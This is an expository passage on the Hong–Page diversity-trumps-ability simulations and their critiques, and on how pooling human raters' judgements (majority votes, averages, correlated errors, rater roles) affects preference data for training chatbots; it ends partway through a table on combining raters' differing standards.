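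Grim and colleagues reply that Thompson's test shows a fault in the measure of diversity. The ten solvers (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (10, 1, 2) differ from one another in every place, so they get the maximum score, yet they use only ten of the 20 available steps. Thompson's printed example shows the same problem. Her ten best solvers and ten random solvers have similar diversity scores, 120 and 131 out of a possible 135, but the best have ten different steps between them and the random solvers have 19.

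Grim and colleagues propose measuring coverage instead, the share of the available steps that at least one member has. They built high-coverage groups by choosing the first member at random, then avoiding, as far as possible, steps that earlier members already had. In the online supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, these groups beat random ones in every condition shown. In a separate 2019 paper, co-author Daniel Singer also found that coverage explains the random groups' success much better than Hong and Page's measure does.

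Thompson's result probably depends on which groups she built, and her article doesn't list them. With steps up to 20, ten random solvers have about 16 different steps on average. A group picked at random from those with the maximum diversity score would have 17 or 18, so it should do slightly better than an ordinary random group, not worse.

The reply seems right about the cause, but Thompson's test still exposed a weakness in Hong and Page's evidence, because they reported the wrong quantity. A random draw works here because it usually produces high coverage without anyone needing to know the solvers' methods. Someone who knew those methods could do better by choosing members whose steps don't overlap.

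### Lucky solvers and skilled solvers

Grim and colleagues repeated the original experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 random rings. The random groups averaged 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the groups of best performers, and scored higher on 97.6% of the rings. The researchers then examined what it meant to be one of the best performers.

On the first of the ten rings that Grim and colleagues list, every top solver has steps 4 and 12, but on the second and third, none of the top solvers has either. Over 100 rings, each of the 12 steps appeared in 20% to 30% of the top heuristics, close to the 25% expected by chance. A high score on one random ring therefore does not predict performance on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest calling these solvers the "luckiest", noting that a good judge of livestock should be reliable with more than one herd.

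Skill carries over from one problem to another only if the problems share some structure. Grim and colleagues created this structure by giving random values to only some of the points on the ring and filling in the rest along straight lines between them, so that values rise and fall gradually. The smoothing factor is roughly the average distance between the points with random values. At a factor of 0, every point gets a random value, as in Hong and Page's simulation.

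On smoother rings, a solver's score on one ring helps predict its score on another, and the same steps keep appearing among the best solvers. At a smoothing factor of 5, steps 1 and 12 each appear in more than 99% of the top heuristics. A solver with step 1 can climb a slope to its top, and one with step 12 has the best chance of jumping across a dip to higher ground. A group of the best solvers still has little variety, but its members now share useful steps.

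With heuristics of three steps of up to 12 each, the best performers overtake the random group at a smoothing factor of about 4, although in the supplement the change comes between 5 and 6. The reversal is consistent but small. At a factor of 6, the best performers average 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the random group averages 0.756. Smoothing does not necessarily make the problem easier. Both groups do much worse than on a random ring, because some dips are too wide for any solver to cross.

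Grim and colleagues suggest that diversity wins mainly where the top performers aren't really experts, but some of their own results complicate this. At a smoothing factor of 1, where random groups still win, 99.9% of the top heuristics include step 1. And when they allow longer steps, random groups regain the lead on rings where skill carries over. At a factor of 8, the best performers win if the longest step is 12, but the random group wins if it is 24. As a rough rule, random groups do better when the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor. So which group wins depends on how many useful methods the experts leave out, as well as on whether they are real experts.

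### Group size, mixed groups and rules for working together

Groups of the best performers have an advantage when groups are small. Grim and colleagues compared groups of three, six and nine, and the random groups did relatively better as size increased. Three random solvers have at most nine different steps, so they can't cover all 12. Larger groups of the best performers add some new steps, but many of their members repeat steps that others already have.

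The results can also depend on how group members work together. In a tournament, all members search from the same point at once, and the best result becomes everyone's starting point for the next round. Hong and Page tried both relays and tournaments and reported that their findings did not seem to depend on the choice. That may be true for random rings, but Grim and colleagues found that on smoother rings a tournament removes much of the advantage the best performers have in a relay. A weak member does less harm in a tournament because the group keeps only the best result of each round, while a relay passes on each member's result. The group can still benefit if the weak member occasionally finds something the others missed.

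Employers rarely have to choose between a group of only top scorers and a fully random one. The supplement also reports results for mixed groups of nine. With tournament rules and steps up to 12, any mixture beat both pure groups at every smoothing factor shown, and groups with three or four top performers did best. In a relay on smoother rings, the best groups had about seven or eight top performers, so even there one or two random members helped. The supplement's charts rescale scores to run from 0 for the worst group to 1 for the best, so they show how the groups rank but not how much a good mixture gains.

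Under all these conditions, a group of the best solvers did far better than its best member alone. Random groups also had an advantage over individuals, but the supplement includes an odd exception. In a relay with steps up to 24 and smoothing factors between 20 and 30, the single best solver beat the random group.

### A problem that rewards skill

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021), in *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving*, argue that the ring is too poor a model of problem solving to test diversity against ability. A heuristic is useful when it can exploit some regularity in the problem, and a random ring has none. A random group whose members together have nearly every step can check almost everything within reach, and this nearly exhaustive search beats the best performers however well their steps suit the problem.

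They therefore added a "stairway" to the random ring. A stairway is a sequence of points with rising values that a solver can climb only with certain steps. One stairway, for example, requires steps of 5 and 12. A solver with both can keep climbing, while a solver with only one soon has to rely on luck. The number of different steps needed measures the problem's complexity.

Reijula and Kuorikoski's follow-up, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), summarises the results. On stairways that require three different steps, the best performers generally won in groups of up to about ten. In larger groups the random solvers caught up, because they again had nearly all the steps between them. Overall, the best performers did better in small groups and on simple stairways, while random solvers had a slight advantage in large groups and on complex stairways. Unlike the original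 ring, this problem gives the recruiter a real choice between members who have the right steps and members who have different ones.

The 2022 paper also tests a model that Hong and Page used in 2001 and that many of their informal explanations still resemble. A solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions. A heuristic reverses a fixed set of them, such as the third and eighth, and keeps the change if it improves the result. When searches began at random points and the heuristics came in varying order, Reijula and Kuorikoski found no systematic difference between random groups and groups of the best. The best performers won when the starting point and order stayed the same as in the individual tests, because they had been selected for success under exactly those conditions.

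Reijula and Kuorikoski think diversity fails to help here because reversals cancel out. Applying the same reversal twice returns a solver to where it started, so a few heuristics can reach only a small part of the problem. Another possible reason is that the best performers shared few heuristics to begin with. There are more than a million ways to choose which of the twenty decisions to reverse, so if the solvers can use any of them, ten top performers may have none in common. The random group would then have no advantage in coverage.

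Results from the same model cast doubt on a broader argument for adding varied members. Hong and Page proved in 2001 that an extra solver may contribute more than the previous one did. Reijula and Kuorikoski found that this happened 23% of the time for groups of three and 12% for groups of eight, but that on average each new member added less than the one before.

### What the reviews conclude

*Mathematical Models and Robustness Analysis in Epistemic Democracy* (Sakai, 2020) was the first systematic review of these models. It started from 352 articles and kept five as its main studies. Landemore and Sakai (2024) screened 2,662 records that cite Hong and Page's paper or Page's book *The Difference* for a larger review, the conference draft *Revisiting Plato's Cave*. Ten studies, six from the database search and four added by hand, were replications or mathematical analyses of the original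 model.

Landemore and Sakai sort the results by how predictable the problem is, which in most of these models means how smooth the ring is. On unpredictable problems, random groups beat the best performers in all the ring-based simulations, including one by Hankins and colleagues in which solvers made errors when passing on their results. On highly predictable problems, the best performers generally win in a relay. Tournament results vary more, and some studies find no difference. Landemore and Sakai also report that Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, found mixed groups best on problems of moderate or high predictability.

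The agreement is less impressive than the number of studies suggests. The review counts seven simulation studies after the original. Five use or build on Singer's version of the model, and the other two are by Reijula and Kuorikoski, whose string model showed no systematic advantage for random groups. The review shows that the result is easy to reproduce on a random ring, but it gives much less reason to think the result would appear in a model built from different assumptions.

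### From simulated solvers to people

The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson compares the question to choosing runners for a relay race, where a coach would pick the fastest. Hong and Page's model refutes the general principle that the best individuals always make the best team, because in at least one coherent model of group problem solving, picking the best individuals gives a worse group than picking at random. The model doesn't have to resemble any real group to refute that principle.

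Many writers have drawn stronger conclusions. Grim and colleagues cite a 2012 article by Robin Nunn, which relied heavily on Hong and Page to argue that doctors should move away from evidence-based medicine towards a variety of approaches. A brief to the US Supreme Court used the result to support diversity in the armed forces. In response, Grim and colleagues point to their own simulations on smoother rings, where the best performers beat random groups. Those results don't show that recruiting more women would hold back science, and by the same reasoning the original simulation doesn't show that it would help.

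Researchers can still use simulations to decide what to measure. In these models, the outcome depends on whether success on one problem predicts success on the next, how many useful methods exist, how much the top performers overlap, how large the group is and how its members combine their work. Researchers would have to measure each of these in the real group, which is difficult. To rank areas of policy by predictability, Landemore and Sakai use an index of how often newspapers mention uncertainty about them. The index suggests leaving monetary policy to experts and involving more citizens in health care. But newspapers may mention uncertainty because an election is close or a budget is late, so the index may be a poor measure of smoothness, which in the models represents whether similar policies have similar effects.

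Some of the conditions are easier to check. A developer who plans to keep only the top-scoring raters could first give every rater a second batch of test comparisons. If the ranking changes completely, the first scores were mostly luck, and selecting raters by them would not improve later judgements.

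## The mathematics of pooled ratings: why judging differs from searching

A developer who has found reliable raters still has to combine their judgements. Hong and Page's solvers combine their own work by building on one another's solutions. Raters usually work separately, on outputs they didn't write and can't change, and the developer then takes a vote or an average.

We assume for now that every comparison has a right answer, as when two replies give different doses of a medicine and only one dose is safe. Raters who want different things from a reply are a separate problem.

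### Hong and Page's conditions applied to raters

| Hong and Page's condition | Counterpart in rating | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| All solvers share one value function | Raters have a shared standard | By assumption, for now |
| No solver makes a solution worse | No rater prefers the worse output | No, raters make mistakes |
| Searching again gains nothing | A rater who judges the same pair twice gives the same answer | Not always |
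| No solver always succeeds | No rater gets every comparison right | Yes |
| Some solver can improve any solution short of the best | For every comparison, some kind of rater can tell which output is better | Depends on the task |
| One kind of solver has the highest ability | One kind of rater is the most accurate | Possibly, but small differences are hard to measure |
| A group stops only where every member is stuck | Rating continues until nobody objects to the result | No, each rater usually judges once, alone |
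| The random draw has full support | Every kind of rater has some chance of joining the pool | Depends on recruitment |
| The pool contains many copies of the best solver | Many raters judge exactly alike | Rarely, though many may make the same mistakes |

A rater's mistake does more harm than a solver's because nobody revisits the result. A solver who sees no way to improve a solution leaves it unchanged, so the next solver can still improve it. A rater who misses the flaw in an output still has to choose, and a vote for the flawed output offsets the vote of a rater who noticed the flaw.

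The relay also works only if the group recognises an improvement once somebody proposes it. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* calls this the "oracle assumption" and argues that it makes political problems look simpler than they are. The assumption is an even bigger problem for rating, because recognising the better output is the whole job that developers pay raters to do.

The Hong–Page theorem can't hold with two options, but giving raters a few more options may not help much. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf (2026) ran a Hong–Page-style search with ten options and found that diverse groups did exactly as well as expert groups.

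### When one rater in ten notices the flaw

Suppose a chatbot writes two replies to a question about a medicine. The first reads better but leaves out a dangerous interaction with another drug. One rater in ten knows about the interaction and prefers the safer reply, and the rest prefer the first. The developer draws raters independently from a large pool.

A group that adopts any improvement a member finds needs only one rater who knows the better answer. If each rater independently has a 10% chance of knowing it, the probability that at least one of n raters does is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 41% for five raters and 61% for nine. A majority vote needs at least three such raters out of five, or five out of nine, so going from five raters to nine lowers the chance of success from about 0.9% to about 0.1%.

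Working apart doesn't by itself explain why the majority fails. If each rater could flag a problem privately and a pharmacist then checked every flag, isolated raters would also reach 41% and 61%. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared a relay with a group of isolated solvers whose best solution was selected afterwards. Which did better depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem, so isolated people can do well if somebody can identify the best solution.

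Valid objections may be hard to tell from false ones. Hong and Page's groups can safely adopt every proposed change because no solver proposes a change for the worse. Suppose instead that each rater independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound reply. Nine raters would then raise at least one false objection 37% of the time. A developer can check a claimed drug interaction in a reference book, but can't look up whether an explanation will mislead beginners. *The more the merrier* (2018), a study of groups whose members don't interact, concludes that large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems whose right answers are hard to demonstrate.

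Recording vote shares instead of majority labels would preserve the dissent. In this example, the safer reply gets 10% of the votes on average. A reward model that fits those shares with the Bradley–Terry formula scores the flawed reply about 2.2 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 9. With majority labels from groups of five, the flawed reply wins 99.1% of the time and its lead grows to about 4.8. Keeping the shares more than halves the lead, but training still pushes the language model towards the flawed reply.

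Also asking raters how they expect others to answer can sometimes recover the minority's answer. Noah Smith, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, describes a method by Prelec, Seung and McCoy that uses these predictions to select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group expected. Suppose raters who know about the interaction expect 10% of the pool to choose the safer reply, and the rest expect 2%. The average expectation is 2.8% and the actual share is 10%, so the method selects the safer reply. Smith reports error rates more than 20% lower than those of standard crowd averages in several applications. The method needs dissenters who realise that most people will miss what they saw, and enough raters to include one. In 59% of groups of five, nobody knows about the interaction, so no way of counting the votes can help.

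### The diversity prediction theorem

Some developers ask for scores instead of choices, and for scores there is an exact relation between diversity and accuracy. Hong and Page's diversity prediction theorem states that

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the ratings.

The variance is the average squared distance between each rating and the group's average. In the proof, s is one rater's score, c is the group's average and t is the true value. The rater's error, s − t, is the sum of s − c and c − t. Squaring that sum gives (s − c)², (c − t)² and 2(s − c)(c − t). The last term averages to zero over the raters because differences from an average always sum to zero, which leaves the variance plus the group's squared error. Romaniega points out that this result is a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

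Take three raters who score a reply's accuracy at 40, 50 and 90. Their average is 60.

| True value | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 466.7 | 466.7 | 0 |
| 40 | 866.7 | 466.7 | 400 |

The ratings are equally diverse in both cases, but the group is exactly right in one and off by 20 points in the other. Diversity alone therefore doesn't make a group accurate. The theorem still guarantees that the group's squared error never exceeds the average squared error of its members, regardless of their skill or how much they influenced one another.

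Raising the variance of the ratings doesn't by itself reduce the group's error, because variance is also part of the average individual error. If the truth is 40 and the three raters had been closer together, at 50, 55 and 75, the variance would be only 116.7, which is 350 lower. The average individual error would also be 350 lower, at 516.7, and the group would still be off by 20 points. A developer can raise the variance while keeping individual error fixed only if the group's average moves closer to the truth, so "more diversity at the same level of ability" is just another description of that improvement.

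Romaniega gives an example with two predictions in which the variance more than triples, from 0.04 to 0.14, and the group's squared error becomes over forty times larger. Romaniega also criticises a lecture in which Page said that a large collective error requires small diversity. The formula requires only that individual error be much larger than the variance, and the variance can be arbitrarily large. Page gets this right in *The Diversity Bonus*, where he says that choosing the most diverse three people makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate.

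The formula can still explain a difference between two existing pools. Suppose both have an average individual error of 500 on the same test items, but the variance averages 100 in the first pool and 400 in the second. The group error is then 400 for the first and 100 for the second. But anyone who knows the individual errors must already know the right answers, and could have calculated the group errors directly.

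The same formula applies to votes if a right choice scores 1, a wrong choice scores 0 and the truth is 1. The variance is 0.09 whether one rater in ten is right or nine in ten are, but the squared group error is 0.81 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. A developer who sees a nine-to-one split can therefore measure how much the raters disagree but can't tell from the split which side is right.

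### Majorities and correlated errors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a result that applies directly to majority labels. As Karge states it, the Condorcet jury theorem concerns an odd number of people who choose independently between two options. Each person has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half. The majority's probability of being right then rises with every pair of people added and approaches 1.

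If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. By the same theorem, adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each is right less than half the time. If nine raters are each right 30% of the time, their majority is right only 10% of the time. The drug interaction is a more extreme case of this.

An average accuracy of 70% can hide such cases. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the comparisons and 10% of the time on the rest, where the worse reply is more appealing. They still average 70%, but a majority vote of nine raters, or even a thousand, is now right only 75% of the time, because it gets nearly all the easy comparisons right and nearly all the deceptive ones wrong.

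The raters in this example may never have met, yet across the whole set of comparisons their errors are correlated. Whenever one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. For scores, a simple formula gives the cost. Suppose the raters' errors average out to zero over many items and are equally large, and each pair of raters has a correlation of ρ. An average of n ratings then has the same expected squared error as an average of

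n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. At a correlation of 0.3, twenty raters are worth 20/6.7, or about three independent ones. A hundred are worth 3.26, and no number is worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.3. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would make the original twenty worth 4.2, a bigger gain than hiring eighty more of the same kind.

That is the best mathematical argument for a varied pool of raters who work separately. It depends on how correlated the raters' errors are, which a developer can't infer from ages and nationalities. It also doesn't cover an error that the pool shares on average. If raters overrate confident replies by ten points on average, the pooled rating will keep that ten-point error however many raters there are.

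Karge models correlated errors with an opinion leader, an outside influence that each voter follows with some probability and otherwise ignores. For raters, the influence might be a reply's length or a misleading line in the instructions. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time when they judge for themselves. If a third of them follow a misleading cue instead, only 75% of the remaining two-thirds are right, which is half of all raters. If more than a third follow it, most raters in a large group will be wrong.

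Karge treats a group as more diverse if its members are less likely to follow the leader, and derives how much added diversity matches a given gain in ability. In one case, voters are 50 percentage points more likely to approve the right option than any wrong one, and they follow the leader 20% of the time. Widening that margin to 60 points raises the group's guaranteed minimum success rate about as much as reducing how often voters follow the leader to just under 15%. That minimum allows for a leader who approves only wrong options, so a group with a higher minimum could still do worse in ordinary conditions.

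### The best mix of raters

A pool can also combine accurate raters who make similar mistakes with less accurate raters who make different ones. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* (Lamberson and Page, 2012) works out the best mix for an averaged forecast when forecasters of the same type have more similar errors than forecasters of different types. In small groups, the most accurate type should be in the majority. In large groups, the type whose members' errors have the lowest covariance should dominate. Covariance measures how much two people's errors tend to go in the same direction, taking their size into account.

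Some invented figures show why size matters. Suppose pharmacists and lay raters score replies about medicines. A single pharmacist has an expected squared error of 100 and a lay rater 200. The covariance is 30 between two pharmacists, 15 between two lay raters and 10 between one of each.

| Group size | Best mix | Expected squared error of best mix | Pharmacists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 pharmacists | 53.3 | 53.3 |
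| 5 | 3 pharmacists, 2 lay raters | 41.2 | 44.0 |
| 9 | 4 pharmacists, 5 lay raters | 30.4 | 37.8 |
| 100 | 22 pharmacists, 78 lay raters | 15.6 | 30.7 |

In a large group, individual errors mostly cancel, leaving the errors that people share. The pharmacists share more of their errors, so they lose their advantage. This is the closest equivalent to the diversity-trumps-ability result in the mathematics of ratings, and both results favour ability in small groups. The top row applies to a developer who collects three ratings per comparison. The figures also assume that lay raters' errors average out to zero, which is doubtful for a specialised subject. Davis-Stober, Budescu, Broomell and Dana (2015) allow for biased forecasters and find that diversity and accuracy trade off linearly in large groups.

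Diversity probably improves averages more than votes. Duijf reports that Keuschnigg and Ganser found in 2017 simulations that diversity matters mainly when people's estimates of a quantity are averaged, and much less when people vote among a few options.

Duijf's own simulations concern choices between two options. Each member of a nine-person team consults five of 13 or 17 sources, some more reliable than others, and sides with the majority of them. The expert team contains the nine most accurate individuals, while members of the diverse teams share as few sources as possible. When the teams voted, the diverse teams did better if the sources were right 70% or 75% of the time on average. The expert team did better at 55% and 60%, and narrowly at 65%.

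The experts relied on so many of the same sources that their team was at most 1.7 percentage points more accurate than its best member. The expert team still beat the diverse team when its members were individually more accurate by more than about eight points. In these simulations, diversity helped most when everyone was already fairly good, which gives little support to the hope that varied novices can replace experts on hard questions.

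### Raters who check different things

Correlation between errors can also be negative. Hong and Page (2009), in *Interpreted and generated signals*, distinguish two kinds of private information. A generated signal is a noisy reading of the truth, like the temperature on a cheap thermometer, and it is reasonable to treat the errors of several such readings as independent. An interpreted signal is a prediction someone makes from the features they happen to look at. Hong and Page prove that if interpreted signals are independent, their correctness is negatively correlated, so one person is more likely to be right where another is wrong.

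Hong, Page and Riolo (2012) build a voting model on this idea in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*. In a small version of the model, a reply passes or fails independently on its facts, its sources and its reasoning, each with probability one half, and counts as good if it passes at least two of the three. A rater who checks only one of these is right 75% of the time. If three raters all check the facts, their majority is also right 75% of the time. Three raters with the same accuracy but independent errors would reach 84%. If one checks the facts, one the sources and one the reasoning, their majority is always right, because no two of them can be wrong about the same reply.

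The result depends on what makes a reply good. Suppose instead that a single failure is enough to make a reply bad, and that each check passes 90% of the time. Each of three raters applies a different check and approves any reply that passes it. A rater working alone is right 83% of the time, but a majority vote is right only 76% of the time, because two of the three raters approve any reply with exactly one failure. Rejecting a reply whenever anyone objects would be right every time. The raters are as varied as before, but a majority vote now makes poor use of that variety. Parunak, Brueckner and colleagues (2013), who include Hong and Page, make the general point that interpreted and generated data need different kinds of aggregation.

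How people are paid can affect what they look at. In simulations, Hong and colleagues compared a flat reward for each correct prediction with a reward that grew as fewer others were correct. If only two people in ten are right, for example, each earns five times as much as when all ten are. The second scheme, combined with learning in isolation, gave the most accurate majorities and the least accurate individuals. Letting people copy successful predictors made the majorities less accurate. A developer who pays or keeps raters according to individual accuracy could therefore encourage them all to check the same features, though real raters may respond differently from simulated ones.

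### Disagreement on questions with right answers

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that disagreement among raters deserves attention even on objective tasks, where it is commonly assumed to be noise. Medical experts, for instance, disagree about how to label clinical data. Fazelpour and Fleisher also imagine an evaluator who sees that a model's output threatens someone's privacy because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues don't know about those datasets, so she is outvoted, like the rater who knows about the drug interaction, and the developer may dismiss her as an outlier.

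Fazelpour and Fleisher give four reasons to value disagreement, and these reasons require different things of the rating process. One is that people with different backgrounds bring different knowledge to a complex task, which reduces correlated errors. Averaging isolated raters' judgments can provide this benefit, as the formula for correlated errors shows. So they overstate their case when they write that the benefits of diversity and disagreement "do not stem from aggregating isolated judgments". Their claim does hold for the more careful exchange of information in mixed groups, which requires contact between raters.

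Disagreement is also evidence about how far to trust a label. A developer who learns that raters split six to three should be less confident than one who learns that they all agreed. This requires a record of every vote but no contact between raters. But agreement is weak evidence when errors are correlated. In the drug example, all five raters choose the dangerous reply 59% of the time.

Fazelpour and Fleisher draw another reason from feminist standpoint theory. On this view, people who have worked together to understand and resist a group's oppression acquire concepts and habits of attention that others lack, and so recognise some harms more reliably. This knowledge will affect a majority label only if the developer recruits many people who have it or gives their votes more weight. If recruitment raised the share of raters who recognise a harm from 10% to 60%, the majority vote of nine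 raters would be correct 73% of the time instead of 0.1%. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that recruiting by demographic group isn't enough, because membership alone doesn't confer the standpoint. They suggest working with community leaders and advocacy organisations.

Their remaining reason is that argument improves thinking. People who expect to be challenged give reasons, look for more evidence and examine the other side's case, and groups that disagree do better on logic puzzles. Raters who submit their votes separately get none of these benefits. Fazelpour and Fleisher propose asking raters to justify their labels, as a less demanding substitute for discussion. A justification could keep the safer reply about the medicine from being outvoted, because somebody can look up whether one drug is dangerous with another, whereas a lone vote for that reply gives them nothing to check.

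Letting raters see one another's reasons makes their errors more correlated if some of them simply defer. Suppose the correlation between nine raters' errors rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The nine were equivalent to five independent raters and are now equivalent to 2.6. To make up the loss, reading the reasons would have to cut each rater's expected squared error almost in half.

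## Arguments about standards: when raters disagree about what is better

So far, every comparison has had a right answer, and raters disagreed only because some of them missed it. But in many of the comparisons that developers collect, raters disagree because they want different things. One rater wants a short summary and another wants a long one, and neither has overlooked anything. Hong and Page's model cannot represent such a dispute, because all its solvers share one value function.

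### One disputed step

The four-solution example from the proof shows how much depends on that condition. There, solver 1 gets stuck at b, solver 2 moves on to c, and solver 1 then finds d, the best solution. If solver 2 doesn't regard c as better than b, it has no reason to move there, and the group stays at b. The pair then ends at b, b, d and d from the four starting points. With b worth 1/2 and d worth 1, the average is 3/4, which is what solver 1 scores alone, so adding solver 2 no longer helps.

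The two solvers may still agree that d is the best solution, but disagreeing about one intermediate step is enough to keep them from reaching it, because neither can get from b to d directly. The opposite disagreement also stops them if the group moves only when everyone consents. Solver 2 proposes c, but solver 1 thinks c is worse than b and refuses, so solver 1 never reaches the only solution that leads to d.

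*Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (Landemore 2013) uses the diversity-trumps-ability result to defend choosing legislators by lot. A random sample of citizens would preserve the population's variety of thought, which Landemore considers more important than the higher individual ability that elections are supposed to secure. Stephen Stich (2014) objected that citizens also differ in their values, and that this undermines her case for democracy in two ways.

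Stich first argues that value differences can end a discussion early, because people who disagree about whether a new proposal is an improvement may have no way to go on. The result then depends more on how good a solution each person could find alone, and experts start from better ones.

Disagreement about what counts as an improvement can shift the advantage from a varied group to a group of experts, as an invented example shows. In the varied group, the first member reaches a solution worth 60, and three others can each add 10. In the expert group, the first member reaches 80, and only one of the others can improve on it, by 5. If everyone recognises every improvement, the varied group wins by 90 to 85. But if each proposed improvement in either group has a one-in-five chance of meeting an objection that ends the discussion, the varied group averages 79.5 and the experts average 84.

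Stich grants that a disputed proposal may lead someone to a further one that both sides prefer, as c leads to d. Landemore suggested to him that a group could vote to adopt a disputed proposal provisionally and continue from there. This would work in the four-solution example. Stich answers that a group that makes the wrong provisional choice may never find the best solution, and that to guard against this it would have to remember every choice it made. Six disputes with two options in each already give 64 possible routes.

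Stich's second point is that calling one group's answers better than another's requires a standard, and people with different values have different standards. Some proposals are best by everybody's standard, but many aren't. He adds that the argument for diversity gives people a reason to favour the diverse group only if its answers will be better by their own values.

Early stopping matters little for raters who work separately, since they have no discussion to stop. The second point applies fully to them, so a developer who says that a more varied pool improved a chatbot has to say by whose standard.

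### Different ends and different means

Landemore had anticipated part of the objection. Her main example is about muggings on a dark bridge in New Haven. Residents first got the police to post a car nearby, but the muggings resumed whenever it left. Someone suggested lights, and a city technician replied that a high-voltage system under the bridge made them hard to install. Someone else thought of solar lamps, an accountant said the city couldn't afford them, and another participant proposed asking for federal stimulus money. The city put up three lamps, and Landemore reports no muggings there from then until November 2010.

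Each suggestion counted as progress because everyone wanted a safer street. Landemore writes that different end goals would have harmed the effort. Residents who disagreed over, say, cost and effectiveness would first have needed a "meta-consensus" on what to aim for. In her 2014 reply to critics, she defended leaving fundamental value differences out of the model.

That is a fair way to build a model that isolates the effect of varied thinking, but it makes the conclusion depend on a condition that is hard for rater pools to meet. Somebody has to choose the trade-off between cost and effectiveness, or between a chatbot's caution and its helpfulness, before varied thinkers can improve anything, and Hong and Page's result doesn't show how to make that choice.

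Page also distinguishes disagreement about goals from disagreement about how to reach them. According to a summary of his book *The Difference* on Steve Denning's website, people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it widen the range of solutions. Disagreement about goals often calls for compromise, though it can also lead to improvements.

In *Making the Difference*, Page (2007) describes a cook with a bland squash soup who reaches for the cumin, notices the curry next to it and decides to add that. A cook who arranged the spices by colour might have added cinnamon. These two cooks can help each other if they want the soup to taste the same way. If one wants it hot and the other wants it mild, the curry improves the soup for only one of them, and a third cook who arranges spices differently won't resolve their disagreement.

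The same article lists the theorem's conditions in plain words but omits a shared goal, without which the theorem fails. A manager who followed Page's list could therefore apply the result to a team whose members want different things. Page does warn elsewhere in the article that people who bring the "fundamental preferences" of their identity group to work may lose track of the organisation's goals. Those preferences are a distraction at a company designing an engine, but a developer who wants to know how different groups would like a chatbot to behave needs to collect them.

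### Three jobs a rater can have

Whether raters share a standard depends partly on what the developer asks of them. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the first, raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. A typical question is which reply best fits company policy. Designers who disagree with a rater's answer can overrule it.

In the second role, raters supply evidence, and designers who ignored it would make a factual mistake. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a phrase offensive.

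In the third role, authority, the raters' choice gives designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, even if the designers think the choice is mistaken. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature. No single rater has this authority, but Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its choices.

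The first three columns below follow Coyne. The last applies the conditions of Hong and Page's theorem.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to do with a split vote | Does the Hong–Page reasoning fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Usually record the majority's choice | Only for finding cases the designers would condemn |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge, and a wide range of them where different people foresee different harms | Usually record the majority's choice | Best of the four |
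| Evidence about a population's preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the population's views well | Record the shares | No, unless raters are forecasting the shares |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Needs a moral argument, with majority rule as a starting point | No |

Coyne thinks worries about diversity are misplaced when raters only extend the designers' judgement, and expects such a pool to lean towards people who resemble the designers. That seems right about values but too strong about methods. Suppose the developer gives all raters the same standard, such as a policy against financial advice. Raters who read replies in different ways may catch disguised advice that one kind of reader would miss and that the designers would condemn on sight.

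The Hong–Page result best fits evidence about facts, because the standard exists whether or not anyone agrees on it. Even there, a majority can outvote the one person who noticed a flaw, which is a reason to doubt Coyne's advice that a majority label is usually enough for facts.

Developers also have an advantage over legislatures because they can know the problem in advance. Landemore prefers to choose an assembly by plain random draw because nobody can predict which problems it will face. If people could predict the problems, she writes, they should generally oversample deviant perspectives. A developer about to collect ratings on medical replies can look for people who would notice what most raters miss.

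When raters give evidence about preferences, the wording of the question determines which mathematics applies to their answers. A rater who answers "Which reply do you prefer?" is one member of a sample and needs no skill. A rater who answers "Would most people find this offensive?" is making a forecast, and several raters' forecasts have the same target. If 40% of a population would object to a song lyric, someone who knows the community well might estimate that figure as accurately as a poll. The diversity prediction theorem applies only to the second question.

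When raters have the authority to decide a question, the better answer is whichever one they settle on, so one group can't outperform another. Coyne would give raters this authority over politically contested matters, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne recognises that who won is a matter of fact, and would have a representative group decide whether the chatbot should respond. But when a developer shows raters two replies and asks which they prefer, each vote covers both questions, even though no group of raters has the authority to change who won.

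A developer can't combine all of these roles in one pool of raters. A developer who dismisses raters for disagreeing with the designers can't claim that the remaining raters represent the public. Coyne calls this mismatch misattribution, and warns that it lets developers appear to pass responsibility to raters while keeping control. Coyne proposes dividing rating into separate dimensions, such as accuracy, offensiveness and style, and choosing a role for each. The developer must still decide how much offensiveness to accept for greater accuracy, and Coyne notes that raters could play any of the same three roles in that decision.

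### One reward for two standards

Developers who fit a single reward to everyone's choices combine the raters' standards, whether they mean to or not. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and each rater always chooses according to that ranking. The answers then win the following shares of their comparisons.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
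|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

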